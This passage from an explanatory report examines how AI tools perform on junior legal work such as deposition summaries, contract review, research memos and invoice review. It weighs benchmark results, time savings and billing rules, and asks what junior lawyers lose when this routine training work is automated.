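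The same vendor's checklist, *When Is an AI-Generated Deposition Summary Ready for Human Approval?* (2026), tells reviewers to test meaning, attribution, qualifiers and citations, and to check the rest of the summary for similar errors when they find one. If the tool has mistaken one leading question for an answer, it may well have done so elsewhere, since lawyers often ask leading questions in depositions.

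People also miss passages that change the meaning of earlier ones. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, asked lawyers and two AI tools how many lawyers had represented Elizabeth Holmes, the former head of the blood-testing company Theranos, when she testified in 2017. Page 2 of the transcript lists three lawyers for her. On page 14, two of Theranos's lawyers say they also represent her as chief executive, so the expected answer was five. Of the two AI tools, only Vincent AI got it right.

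### How the tools compare with lawyers

That question came from the Vals Legal AI Report of February 2025. Eight large law firms helped write the questions and reference answers, and a staffing company found independent lawyers of average skill to answer the questions without AI. The lawyers had two weeks and thought the work came from an ordinary client. A language model then graded all the answers by checking whether each contained the required facts.

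The results for the work most like a deposition summary were:

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool | Other AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey Assistant) | 64.8% |
| Summarizing documents | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) | 58.9% to 72.1% |
| Writing a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey Assistant) | 66.9% and 78.0% |

Of the 54 facts required in the transcript test, the lawyers supplied 29, Vincent AI 35 and Harvey Assistant 42. Harvey's lead over the lawyers is probably real, but Vincent's lead of six facts could be due to chance. Nobody had to summarize a whole deposition. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers may have done better on chronologies because practice helps in judging which events matter.

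Some of the lawyers' low scores came from short answers. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for breach, they correctly answered yes but didn't mention that the other party sometimes had time to fix the breach first. All the AI tools mentioned this. In practice, a lawyer would know who wanted the answer and why, and might write more. The vendors also had an advantage because they chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw from any task before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from three. Vals AI disclosed that at least one participant was also its customer.

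The models have improved a lot since then, but the newest Vals results for this kind of work do not include lawyers. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses 120 private tasks from a benchmark by Harvey, the company behind Harvey Assistant. An AI agent gets a folder of files and has to produce finished legal work, which two language models grade against a list of criteria. As of November 19, 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 27.1% of the tasks.

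Both figures describe the same work. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a sample task with 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the files. A model that meets 96.3% of criteria would miss about two of the 57 on average, and the task would count as failed. Harvey argues against partial credit because a deal memo with eight of ten serious risks isn't 80% useful when one of the missing two could ruin the deal. That is a fair point about serious risks, but not every criterion is that important. Without scores for lawyers, readers also can't tell how often a competent associate would meet all 57.

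A lawyer needs a summary to be accurate as well as complete, and a firm that chooses a tool only for completeness could end up with one that hallucinates more. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses tasks from the same private collection but gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, meaning an unsupported statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, and scored 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% of the criteria but had only about three material hallucinations per 100 tasks, and ranked first with a score of 20.8%.

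These benchmarks cover 24 practice areas, including litigation, and are only an indirect guide to how well models summarize depositions. Vendors' accuracy claims, such as Rev's guarantee about citations, are not a good substitute.

### Whether a summary helps the reader

Even a good summary may save little time if the reader has to check it against the original. In a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, which Worledge and colleagues describe, 206 law students worked with complaints from lawsuits. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students took 30% less time with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone did not improve their speed or the quality of their work.

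The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, and a complaint is usually far shorter than a deposition transcript, so the experiment doesn't show that summaries of long transcripts are useless. But the explanation may still hold, since readers of a summary without references have to find the source themselves, whereas a highlight takes them straight to it.

A later study fits this explanation. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant for a Los Angeles court that handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, where the defendant has usually not responded. Court lawyers spend about four minutes per case on average, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files of around 55 pages. For each requirement, the assistant recommends an answer and highlights the quotes or tables that support it. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those who used the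 assistant were 26% faster and 6% more accurate on the average requirement than those who worked without AI. The gains were largest on requirements that took a lot of searching through the file.

The students who used the assistant got both the recommendations and the quotes, so the comparison can't show how much the quotes alone contributed. They also answered fixed questions, such as whether the debt was too old to sue over, while a lawyer reading the engineer's deposition may not know in advance what to ask. Still, the trial is a reason to expect more from a summary with links to page and line than from the plain summaries of 2024.

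### Contract review

In a company purchase, a junior associate prepares a table of contract clauses for the buyer, which is the equivalent of a deposition summary. One of Artificial Analysis's sample tasks closely matches this job. The agent gets an internal memo and a set of contracts from a data room, and has to write a report on every change-of-control and assignment clause.

In the 2025 Vals report, all the tools could copy out the assignment clause of a contract that had a section called "Assignment". When asked for disclaimers of warranties, which appeared in three separate clauses, each tool found at least one but none found all three. Some tools also failed to recognize a most-favored-nation clause, a promise to treat a customer as well as any other, because the contract didn't use that name. On the hardest question, which asked for 40 pieces of information across three credit agreements,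 CoCounsel got 62% right and the lawyers got 39%.

Lawyers were clearly better at redlining, which means marking or reviewing changes to a contract. They scored 79.7%, against 53.6% for Vincent AI and 65.0% for Harvey Assistant (Vals AI also gives 59.4% for Harvey). In one example, the lawyers easily found a single clause that had been added on page 11. Vincent AI could not separate the new text from the old, and Harvey Assistant reported the real change along with many that nobody had made.

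These weaknesses have shrunk. On the company purchase tasks in the November 2026 results, Gemini 4 Argon met 97.3% of the criteria. A missed clause is still hard to notice in a table of 300 contracts, because an empty cell can mean either that the contract has no such clause or that the tool didn't find it. A reviewer can check a reported clause by opening the link, but has to search the contract to check an empty cell.

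### Research memos

For a research memo, the tool has to find the relevant statutes and court decisions before it can summarize them. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that, on 210 questions, lawyers working without AI were 71% accurate and four AI products were between 79% and 81% accurate. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist legal products but cited weaker sources. Lawyers did better on roughly a third of the question types, including those that required reconciling conflicting authorities. The three largest legal research companies did not take part.

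Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) uses questions like those that junior associates and paralegals research. In one, a freight company leases two refrigerated trailers, the compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt before repairing them. Can the company stop paying the leasing firm? The answer depends on whether the contract is a finance lease, in which the leasing firm only supplies the money. If it is, the company generally has to keep paying.

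The best model answered 55.8% of the questions completely as of November 5, 2026. The figure a year earlier was 80%, but the new test is stricter and counts an answer as correct only if it contains every required element, about nine per question. Questions involving conflicting authorities were still the hardest. Across all models tested, 21% of answers to these questions were complete, compared with 28% of answers overall, and every model did worse on them than on the rest.

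Links to sources help less in a legal memo than in a deposition summary. Thomson Reuters (2026), describing its own test, warns of answers that apply the right legal rule incorrectly, leave out an important issue, or cite a real case that doesn't support the point. A paralegal can confirm in a minute that a case exists, but someone has to read and understand the case to know whether it supports the memo. Links also won't lead a reader to an issue that the memo leaves out.

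### Invoice review

Companies check their law firms' bills against written guidelines that may rule out payment for clerical work, excessive research, or several tasks lumped together in one entry. In *Better Bill GPT*, Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) compared six language models with people on 50 invoices containing 492 entries. Nine experienced reviewers decided which entries the company should dispute.

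| Reviewer | Correct decision on the whole invoice | F1 on individual entries |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 82% to 92% | 52% to 81% |
| Experienced lawyers | 72% | 43% |
| Early-career lawyers | 70% | 40% |
| Experienced non-lawyers | 68% | 37% |

The authors work for Onit, which sells legal software, and their test covered only 50 invoices. The nine experts largely agreed on what to dispute but often disagreed on why. The reviewers also had no information about the cases behind the bills, which a company's own lawyer would normally have. A four-hour research entry, for example, may look excessive to someone who doesn't know that the judge asked for an extra brief.

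Even so, all six models beat all three groups of people on both measures. Five years or more of legal experience added only two or three points, so the task seems to depend more on patiently following rules than on legal judgment. The same team reported in an earlier study that models could match people's accuracy in contract review.

### What people still check

Most lawyers now use these tools for at least some work. In Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), a survey of 300 legal professionals at US companies, 37% used generative AI extensively and 49% used it for selected tasks. LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a survey of 543 UK legal professionals in mid-2026, puts use at 94% and finds that worries about inaccurate output are rising. These usage figures don't show which results people check, so the division of work described here is partly an inference from the tests and from professional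 rules.

Software can do the mechanical steps alone, such as turning a scan into text, attaching page and line numbers, and finding a clause with an obvious heading in a short contract. In some document reviews, it also decides whether each document is responsive, and people check only a sample. Invoice review is well suited to the same approach, at least for fixed rules such as deadlines and spending caps.

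For deposition summaries, chronologies, contract tables and research memos, the tool writes the first version and a person checks it. Harvey presents its benchmark as a way to find out where agents can do all, some or none of a task. The best model completes about a quarter of the tasks in full, so agents can usually do only some of the work. Clio, though it has a product to promote, advises that a legal professional verify every summary before anyone relies on it for a cross-examination or a motion. One practical reason, according to Lexitas' *What Legal Teams Should Know About AI Deposition Summaries* (2026), is that the lawyer remains responsible under Rule 11 of the federal rules for what a court filing contains. A junior associate or paralegal can do the checking by opening the cited lines, and may never read the other pages.

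Senior lawyers still make the decisions that depend on facts outside the file or on what the client wants. They decide how to deal with two conflicting court rulings, which contract changes to insist on, and whether an overcharge is worth disputing with the firm that sent the bill. A tool can report that the engineer changed March to May, but the supermarket's trial lawyer has to decide whether to raise the correction in front of the jury.

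## How much time AI saves and who keeps the savings

A language model can summarize the engineer's 300-page deposition in minutes, but an associate has to tell it what to look for and then check the result. The time a firm really saves is:

- Net saving = old time − (time to instruct the tool + time to run it + time to check and correct the result)

The time an AI tool saves usually depends most on how long its output takes to check. The tool's running time matters only if someone has to wait for it. Suppose an associate used to spend ten hours summarizing a deposition, with 7.5 hours for reading (at a minute and a half per page) and 2.5 for writing. With the tool, writing the instructions takes 30 minutes and running it takes five.

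| What the associate does with the AI summary | Checking and correcting | Total time | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the cited lines for each of 150 statements, at a minute each | 2 h 30 min | 3 h 5 min | 6 h 55 min (69%) |
| Reads the whole transcript and spends an hour on corrections | 8 h 30 min | 9 h 5 min | 55 min (9%) |
| Reads the whole transcript and rewrites the summary | 10 h | 10 h 35 min | a loss of 35 min |

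The first method is quick because it skips most of the transcript, so it could miss a correction like the engineer's change from March to May. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that lawyers who check as thoroughly as their duties require may save little or nothing. A passage quoted by Above the Law calls the net value of AI to legal practice "grossly overestimated". A practitioner's reply in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, objects that the article contains no new empirical evidence and that lawyers can use AI for the parts of a case where it helps. Savings do differ from task to task, but the reply doesn't show how large they are.

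*From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists a lawyer's options when checking an AI tool's output takes a lot of time. She can turn down the task, do it without the tool, or use the tool only for parts where its reliability is known and the output is easy to check. She can also check everything, even if that means redoing the work, or check what she can and accept some risk on the rest. She may not rely on the output without any review. She needs evidence that the tool is reliable for the particular task, not just for legal work in general.

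The person who saves time with AI may not be the one who checks the work. *AI Debt* describes how unchecked AI work shifts the burden to managers, colleagues, clients and judges. If an associate billing $600 an hour saves five hours on a memo, the time is worth $3,000. If a partner billing $1,200 an hour then spends two extra hours correcting the memo, the net saving falls to $600.

### Three trials with law students

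The best evidence on how much time AI saves comes from experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without it. For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 students at the University of Minnesota four typical junior legal tasks in the summer of 2023. After about two hours of video training, each student did two tasks with GPT-4 and two without AI. The researchers paid a flat fee, so nobody gained by working slowly, and told the students to work as if for a cost-sensitive client. The students recorded their own time, and the researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

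| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 | 122 | 24% | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32% | +0.24 |
| Employee handbook section | 37 | 29 | 21% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | 12% | −0.07 |

Only the contract grades improved by more than chance could easily explain. Together, the four tasks took 8.5 hours without GPT-4 and 6.9 with it, a saving of 19%. The memo lowered the overall saving because it took the longest and sped up the least. On the complaint and the contract, weaker students' grades improved more than stronger students', but fast and slow students saved about the same amount of time.

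These results are now mainly of historical interest. Choi and colleagues expected better tools and more practice to increase the savings. A second trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), tested two newer tools in the fall of 2024. One was OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, which then ran on GPT-4o and bases its answers on legal sources it looks up. The 127 students, from Minnesota and the University of Michigan, each did six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI.

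LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports the working paper's finding that, on five of the six tasks, Vincent AI cut the time by 14% to 37% and o1-preview by 12% to 28%. Quality improved on four tasks, by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and by 10% to 28% with o1-preview. Neither tool improved the nondisclosure agreement, the only deal document. The work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations and the work done with Vincent AI contained three. Needham's *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (2025) describes the Vincent AI count as about the same as for students without AI.

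The published article highlights a larger number, a productivity gain of 50% to 130% on five tasks. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), the trial's registered design, defines productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes spent, so the gain isn't the share of time saved. If a student's score rises from 4.0 to 4.8 and the time falls from 100 minutes to 70, productivity rises by 71%, but a client who pays by the hour saves only 30%.

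Even this formula doesn't fully explain the biggest gains. The working paper reports productivity gains of up to 140% for o1-preview, but combining its largest time saving with its largest quality gain gives only about 78%. One likely reason is that the researchers averaged the students' individual ratios, and a few very fast students can raise such an average. The time savings are therefore a better guide for a firm estimating hours.

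Students again reported their own working times. The researchers registered the design about six weeks after the work ended, so registration does little to guard against choosing the analysis after seeing the data. Two law firms helped pay for the trial. Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that OpenAI and Vincent AI's owner provided free access but no money.

The third trial, published in July 2026, is the Los Angeles study of default judgments, in which the assistant ran on GPT-4.1. Worledge and colleagues found that the assistant cut the time spent on each legal requirement by 26%, or about 13 seconds, from about 49 seconds to 37. Students saved 34% on finding and checking the date of the last payment, which meant searching several pages. They saved only 7% on confirming that the file contained a credit agreement or statement, and that difference could be due to chance. These results fit the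 formula, because AI saves the most time when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm.

Students may have saved some of the time by checking the assistant's work too little. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without AI got right. They lost less from these errors than they gained from its correct recommendations.

If the court's own lawyers saved the same share of the four minutes they spend on each request, they would gain about a minute per request, or some 520 hours a year across 30,000 requests. The court doesn't bill anyone for those hours, so it could spend them on more careful review. It has reason to, since an audit of 188 judgments it had granted found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them.

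Much stronger models have come out since the four used in these trials. They probably save more time on drafting, but they shorten checking only if lawyers have good reason to check less. The trials used students rather than practicing lawyers, didn't count a supervisor's time, and didn't test what the students could later do without AI. A separate trial at Minnesota addresses that last question.

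### Larger claims from firms and vendors

Figures from outside the trials are often much higher, such as DLA Piper's cut of nearly 90% in due diligence and the 98% that Relativity advertised for document review. AI may well save more time in reading hundreds of similar contracts than in writing one memo, and the tools are newer than those in the trials. But firms and vendors choose which projects to publicize, and their figures may leave out some of the time spent checking, as Relativity's seems to.

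Surveys don't measure how long the same task takes with and without AI. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) compares two vendors' reports from October 2026. Clio reports that AI is raising billable hours, while Everlaw reports that companies' legal departments are using AI to cut their use of outside law firms. Both could be true, because a lawyer who finishes sooner can take on another client while a large company keeps more work in-house.

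### One matter, 100 hours reduced to 20

Suppose a first-year associate used to spend 100 hours reviewing contracts for a company purchase and now spends 20, including the time to instruct the tool and check its output. The firm charges $600 an hour and the client pays in full. The associate's $225,000 salary, spread over 1,800 hours, costs the firm $125 an hour. These hypothetical figures leave out overhead, the price of the tool and the partner's time.

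| Arrangement | Client paid before | Client pays now | Who gains at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly billing | $60,000 | $12,000 | The client saves $48,000 |
| Fixed fee | $60,000 | $60,000 | The firm has 80 hours to use elsewhere |
| Client refuses to pay for first-years, and the firm absorbs the time | $0 | $0 | The firm gives away $2,500 of salaried time instead of $12,500 |
| Client refuses to pay for first-years, and a fourth-year does the work at $800 an hour | $80,000 | $16,000 | The client saves $64,000 |

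Under hourly billing, the firm loses $48,000 of revenue but still pays the associate's salary. To make up the loss on this matter alone, it would have to charge $3,000 an hour for the remaining hours. The firm loses nothing if it has enough other work for the associate to bill the 80 hours to other clients. If business is slow, some of those hours go unbilled.

With a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving, but it earns no extra money until it finds a use for the 80 hours. The advantage may also be temporary, because a client who learns that the review takes 20 hours will ask for a lower price next time. A price of $36,000 would split the $48,000 saving equally between them. Ten more hours of checking would add $6,000 to an hourly bill, but under a fixed fee the firm pays for those hours and so has a reason to stop checking sooner.

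Some clients had stopped paying for the newest lawyers long before language models arrived. In a 2011 survey for the *Wall Street Journal*, more than a fifth of corporate legal departments said they refused to pay for first- or second-year lawyers on at least some matters. They objected to paying several hundred dollars an hour for somebody to learn the job. With AI, they can also ask why a beginner should write a first draft at all.

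A firm with such a client can still let a first-year do the work and write off the time. With AI, this costs the firm $2,500 instead of $12,500, but the associate gets 20 hours of practice instead of 100, and much of it is checking. If the firm gives the matter to a fourth-year, the first-year gets no practice from it. Before AI, a fourth-year with 100 hours of contracts to read would have wanted help, and a partner might have found a way to pay for it. Now that the work takes 20 hours, the fourth-year can do it alone.

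The client can also keep the whole matter in-house. If one of its own lawyers can review the contracts in 20 hours with the same tool, the client doesn't need to hire a firm. The firm then loses the whole fee instead of part of it, and neither the partner nor the junior gets any of the work.

Whether associates fill the other 80 hours depends on how much new work comes in. An associate who filled an 1,800-hour year with 18 such matters would now need 90. Lower prices could bring in some of this work. A buyer that used to pay for a review of its target's 50 largest contracts might now ask for all 300, and people who could not afford a lawyer might hire one. But demand would have to grow fivefold to restore the old hours in this example, and companies don't make five times as many acquisitions because contract review costs less.

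### What the ethics rules allow firms to charge

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organization, addressed both billing for AI-assisted work and checking AI output in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. ABA opinions are influential but not binding. They interpret model rules that most states have adopted in some form, and each state applies its own version of those rules.

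Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only the time they actually spend. The ABA took this position in a 1993 opinion, which Thomson Reuters quotes in its commentary on the new one. In the contract example, the firm may bill 20 hours, including time spent writing instructions and checking results. It may not bill 100 hours, even if the work used to take that long or the client would have considered $60,000 a fair price.

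Whether a firm can bill a client for the software depends on how the firm uses it. A tool that the firm uses for its work in general, like a word processor, is normally overhead, and the firm shouldn't bill for it separately unless the client has agreed. When an outside provider charges for each use, the firm may pass on the actual cost if it has told the client in advance. Lawyers generally may not bill a client for learning to use a tool they will also use for other clients, unless the client asked for that tool and agreed to pay for the learning.

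The opinion's most disputed claim is that if AI makes the work much faster, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* considers this a mistake, and Thomson Reuters also criticizes the opinion's treatment of fees. There is a good argument on their side. A client who agrees to a fixed fee is buying a result, and the firm bears the loss if the work takes longer than planned. If the firm must also give up the gain when the work goes faster, it has less reason to offer fixed fees or invest in AI. But clients often can't tell how much work a task requires, and a rule on reasonable fees protects them from paying $60,000 for an afternoon's work. Because the opinion says "may", firms have some room to keep their old fixed fees, though they should be able to explain what the client is paying for.

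The opinion sets no fixed amount of checking, because the necessary review depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts and found them accurate. This allows something close to the quick method for the deposition, but only after a test, and the firm has to count the testing hours too. A 40-hour test spread over 90 matters would add less than half an hour to each. For a firm with only one such matter, the test would take twice as long as the 20-hour review.

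### Whether clients' bills have fallen

So far, the savings have not reduced the total that clients pay large law firms. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025) reports that, in a Citigroup survey of more than 200 firms, demand grew by 1.9%, rates by 9.6% and revenue by 11.3% in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the revenue growth therefore came from higher prices.

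Law firm revenue kept growing in 2026. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports Wells Fargo figures for more than 140 firms. Their revenue rose 12.4% from a year earlier while their lawyers worked 4.8% more hours, so revenue per hour worked rose by about 7%. Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* attributes the results to record billing rate increases, strong demand and higher productivity.

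AI may still be saving time even though demand for legal work has grown. Some of the new demand comes from the AI boom, because companies need lawyers when they build data centers and raise money for them. This work can hide a fall in hours elsewhere, and industry totals don't separate juniors' hours from partners'. A firm can also use AI to cut the hours on one matter and charge more per hour on the next. Researchers can't tell from industry totals whether clients are getting the savings. They would have to compare bills for similar matters over time.

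Higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean AI has raised profits, either. Citigroup found that costs were rising fast too. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) reports that technology spending grew by 9.7%, and spending on knowledge management (the systems that hold a firm's precedents and know-how) has risen by 37.2% since 2021. Clients are also paying more slowly. In the Wells Fargo figures, the amount of work that firms had done but not yet been paid for grew by 17.7%, faster than revenue.

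Pricing may be changing more in the United Kingdom, where a growing share of work is charged at fixed fees or at fees based on its value to the client, according to LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026), though hourly billing remains common there too. The accountancy firm PwC said the 100 largest UK firms were still growing in October 2026, but warned that the top ten were pulling away from the rest and that firms might be overlooking new kinds of competitors (Rose, 2026, *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms*).

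Junior lawyers' hours may fall before fees generally do. In the Citigroup survey, 63% of large firms expected generative AI to change their leverage, up from 43% a year earlier, and only 37% planned larger summer classes. Gretta Rusanow, who heads Citigroup's advisory work for law firms, expected AI to remove potentially tens of thousands of hours of work that would typically go to first- and second-year associates. She also expected clients to want more experienced lawyers. Firms could then keep raising revenue by selling senior lawyers' time at higher rates while their newest lawyers have less work.

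## What routine work taught junior lawyers

How much new lawyers lose when they stop doing this work depends on what it taught them. A task can give a novice exposure to real material, practice making decisions, and feedback on whether those decisions were right. An associate who reviews 5,000 of the refrigeration manufacturer's emails gets plenty of exposure and plenty of practice deciding which ones are responsive. If nobody checks those decisions, the associate gets no feedback and may repeat the same mistake for weeks.

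### What each task taught

A former associate explains in Vault's *The Truth About Doc Review* that partners and senior associates won't look at all the documents, so the person who has read them can help with deposition preparation and strategy. The associate also had research projects and memos, and admits that review might have been frustrating if it had filled every hour. Bloomberg Law's *Got Doc Review?* advises juniors to build a chronology and a list of key people as they read, and to ask to be told about strategy. Much of the benefit seems to come from connecting the reading with the rest of the case, which juniors often have to do themselves.

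In *AI is Removing the Work that Taught Lawyers how to Become Lawyers*, Ng (2026), a partner at Ashurst Perkins Coie, recalls learning through research to tell a useful authority from one that only looked relevant. Ng also describes getting drafts back covered in comments, which showed how differently an experienced lawyer saw a problem whose answer had seemed obvious.

The table applies these distinctions to four common tasks. The last two columns are judgments, not measurements. Lawyers write far less about deposition summaries than about document review, so that row is based mainly on what the task requires.

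| Task | What it taught | Does the lesson need this task? | What remains when AI does the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | How people in a business write, which documents matter, how to recognize privilege. Feedback was often thin. | Mostly not. A few hundred documents discussed with a senior lawyer might teach more than 20,000 read alone. | Checking samples, deciding doubtful privilege questions and reading flagged documents. The junior sees fewer ordinary documents to compare them with. |
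| Deposition summaries | How witnesses hedge, evade and correct themselves, and which answers are useful at trial. | Partly. Attending depositions also shows why the lawyer asked each question, but few juniors attend many. | Opening the cited lines. The junior may never read the testimony that the summary leaves out. |
| Due diligence | What normal contract clauses look like, where risks hide, how a clause can affect the price. | It takes many real contracts to learn what is normal, but probably not 300 for every deal. | Confirming the clauses the tool reports, looking for ones it missed, and explaining what they mean for the deal. |
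| Research memos | Judging authorities, structuring an argument, and seeing one's reasoning criticized. | Largely yes. The junior has to get from a question to an answer and have someone criticize it, but the question need not come from a paying client. | Reading the cited cases and looking for missing issues. The junior sees an answer before forming one. |

Interns get a little of all this training. A ten-week placement is too short for much practice, so its main value is exposure to the work and perhaps the intern's first memo marked up by a practicing lawyer. If AI writes that memo, the intern can still learn from the lawyer's comments, but the comments won't address the intern's own reasoning.

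For most paralegals, routine work is the job itself rather than a step toward becoming a lawyer, but it still builds expertise. A paralegal who has indexed every exhibit and read every transcript may know the file better than anyone else on the case, and a new associate can ask them where to look. If software does the indexing, the paralegal learns less about the case and the associate may lose an informal teacher.

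### Learning by seeing, taking part and being corrected

Some of what juniors learn is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), gave the example of recognizing a face, which people can do without being able to explain exactly how. Similarly, a senior lawyer may sense after two lines that an indemnification clause is unusual without being able to list everything that gave it away. A written checklist can pass on only part of this knowledge. The best argument for having juniors read a lot of contracts is that they need to see enough ordinary clauses for an odd one to stand out.

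In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger described newcomers who learn by doing small but real jobs at the edge of expert work and gradually take on more. Apprentice tailors in Liberia began with finishing tasks such as hems and buttons. Cutting the cloth, where mistakes were most expensive, came last, when they already knew how the pieces fitted together.

Lave and Wenger also described apprenticeships that failed. In some American supermarkets, apprentice butchers spent their time wrapping meat where they could not watch the experienced cutters, so they did useful work but learned little of the trade. An associate who prepares exhibits for a deposition and then sits in on it is like the tailors. One who reviews documents for months in a separate room, without speaking to the trial team, is more like the butchers.

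The psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer put more weight on correction. Their 1993 article on expert performance, based partly on a study of violinists, defined deliberate practice as activity designed to improve a particular skill, with feedback and repeated attempts. They distinguished this from ordinary work, where people have to deliver a reliable result and so tend to rely on methods they already know instead of practicing what they do badly.

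These theories differ on how much an associate learns from coding 20,000 documents alone. Polanyi's theory suggests that the associate would learn something just from seeing so much material. Under Lave and Wenger's, learning would depend on contact with the people running the case, and under Ericsson's, the associate would improve little without correction. The theories agree much more about a research memo that a partner returns with detailed comments, because it combines exposure to legal material, contact with a senior lawyer and correction. Losing the memo could therefore do more harm than losing the document review, even though the review took many more hours.

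### Why the loss could be serious

In *The training crisis*, an essay for Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, Roberts and Wilkins (2026) argue that document review, research, first drafts and due diligence are a junior lawyer's apprenticeship. In their view, a first-year associate who reads thousands of documents for a deal learns what normal clauses look like, how parties negotiate and where to look for risks. They say this experience lets her, a decade later, advise a client on a decision that could determine whether the company succeeds or fails.

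Roberts and Wilkins reason that people can learn to use AI tools well in months but need years to develop legal judgment. An experienced lawyer can therefore learn the tools faster than a new lawyer who is good with them can develop judgment. Roberts and Wilkins add that the need for judgment grows as AI improves, because the remaining errors, such as a plausible clause that is slightly wrong for the deal, are harder to see.

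Nik Guggenberger, the Houston law professor, told Axios that if the work that trains junior associates is automated, they will have no real material left to train on. Law schools are not set up to provide that training instead. *The Undertraining of Lawyers* (2009) cites Carnegie Foundation research that concluded that law schools concentrate on legal analysis and leave the rest of a new lawyer's education to on-the-job apprenticeship. In a survey of more than 300 law students, lawyers and staff, BARBRI (2026), a bar exam preparation company, found that lawyers wished they had learned more in law school about the mechanics of deals and the practical side of litigation.

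Checking AI output may not replace what juniors learned by doing the work themselves. In *AI risks hollowing out the law firm apprenticeship model*, Gupta (2026), a Canadian law student about to graduate, argues that reviewing a contract without help builds a lawyer's ability to recognize problems, while reviewing it after AI has flagged them only tests that ability. He also wants articling students to use AI as much as possible, provided they still do some analysis unassisted. His summer firm in Toronto put signs in the elevators banning AI from client matters.

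Julie Marcus, a lawyer who works across the Asia-Pacific region, told LSJ, an Australian magazine for lawyers, that constantly verifying AI output will work like a flight simulator and build juniors' confidence quickly. But a simulator gives immediate feedback, such as showing a pilot that the plane is losing height, whereas a junior who misses a change-of-control clause learns of the mistake only if somebody else finds it. Even with such feedback, as Roberts and Wilkins point out, pilots must serve as co-pilots before they fly alone. In the same LSJ article, the legal scholar Sergio Sulmicelli expects AI to give young lawyers more time for legal reasoning but warns that they may lose some skills.

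These arguments all rest on experience. Roberts and Wilkins do not measure what associates learn from reviewing documents, and they concede that the traditional methods may be neither necessary nor especially effective. Wilkins often says that nobody has shown that reading documents at 3 a.m. in a warehouse in Phoenix is a good way to learn to spot privilege.

### Much of the review had already moved

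Large firms began moving document review away from their associates well before language models could do it. In an early example, the San Francisco firm Orrick opened a center in Wheeling, West Virginia, in 2002 for back-office work, and by 2009 the center was also serving clients (Orrick, 2019). Around its tenth anniversary, the center had 26 lawyers on document review and another 17 "career associates" who prepared witnesses and wrote drafts for lawyers elsewhere in the firm, according to ABA Journal's *Restored Factory Sees Shift from Tin Works and Kerosene Lamps*.

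WilmerHale set up a similar center in Dayton, Ohio. ABA Journal's *WilmerHale Is Hiring in Ohio* reported that the firm was recruiting 40 lawyers there, including recent graduates, to review documents. In 2011, Above the Law put the pay for such jobs at around $60,000, compared with $160,000 for a new associate on the ordinary track at a large firm. The lower-paid lawyers could not become partners.

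The 2008 financial crisis was the turning point in Canada, according to Precedent's *The lucrative days of document review are over* (2017). Anne Glover of the Toronto firm Blakes recalled that by 2009 clients were telling the firm to use outside companies, which paid contract lawyers much less than Blakes paid its associates. Glover won some of the work back from 2013 by hiring staff lawyers specifically to do it. Her team grew to 19 and spent about a quarter of its time on due diligence and other tasks. Another Toronto firm, Torys, opened an office in Halifax in 2014, where five staff lawyers came to specialize in contract review.

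Document review moved gradually from law firms to specialist vendors. In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), the research organization RAND studied 57 cases at eight very large companies. Outside law firms still received most of the spending on review in 45 of the 49 cases with usable figures, but the companies' legal departments were taking control of at least the first reading and sending it to vendors. The companies were not a representative sample, and some of the money paid to law firms may have gone to contract lawyers they hired.

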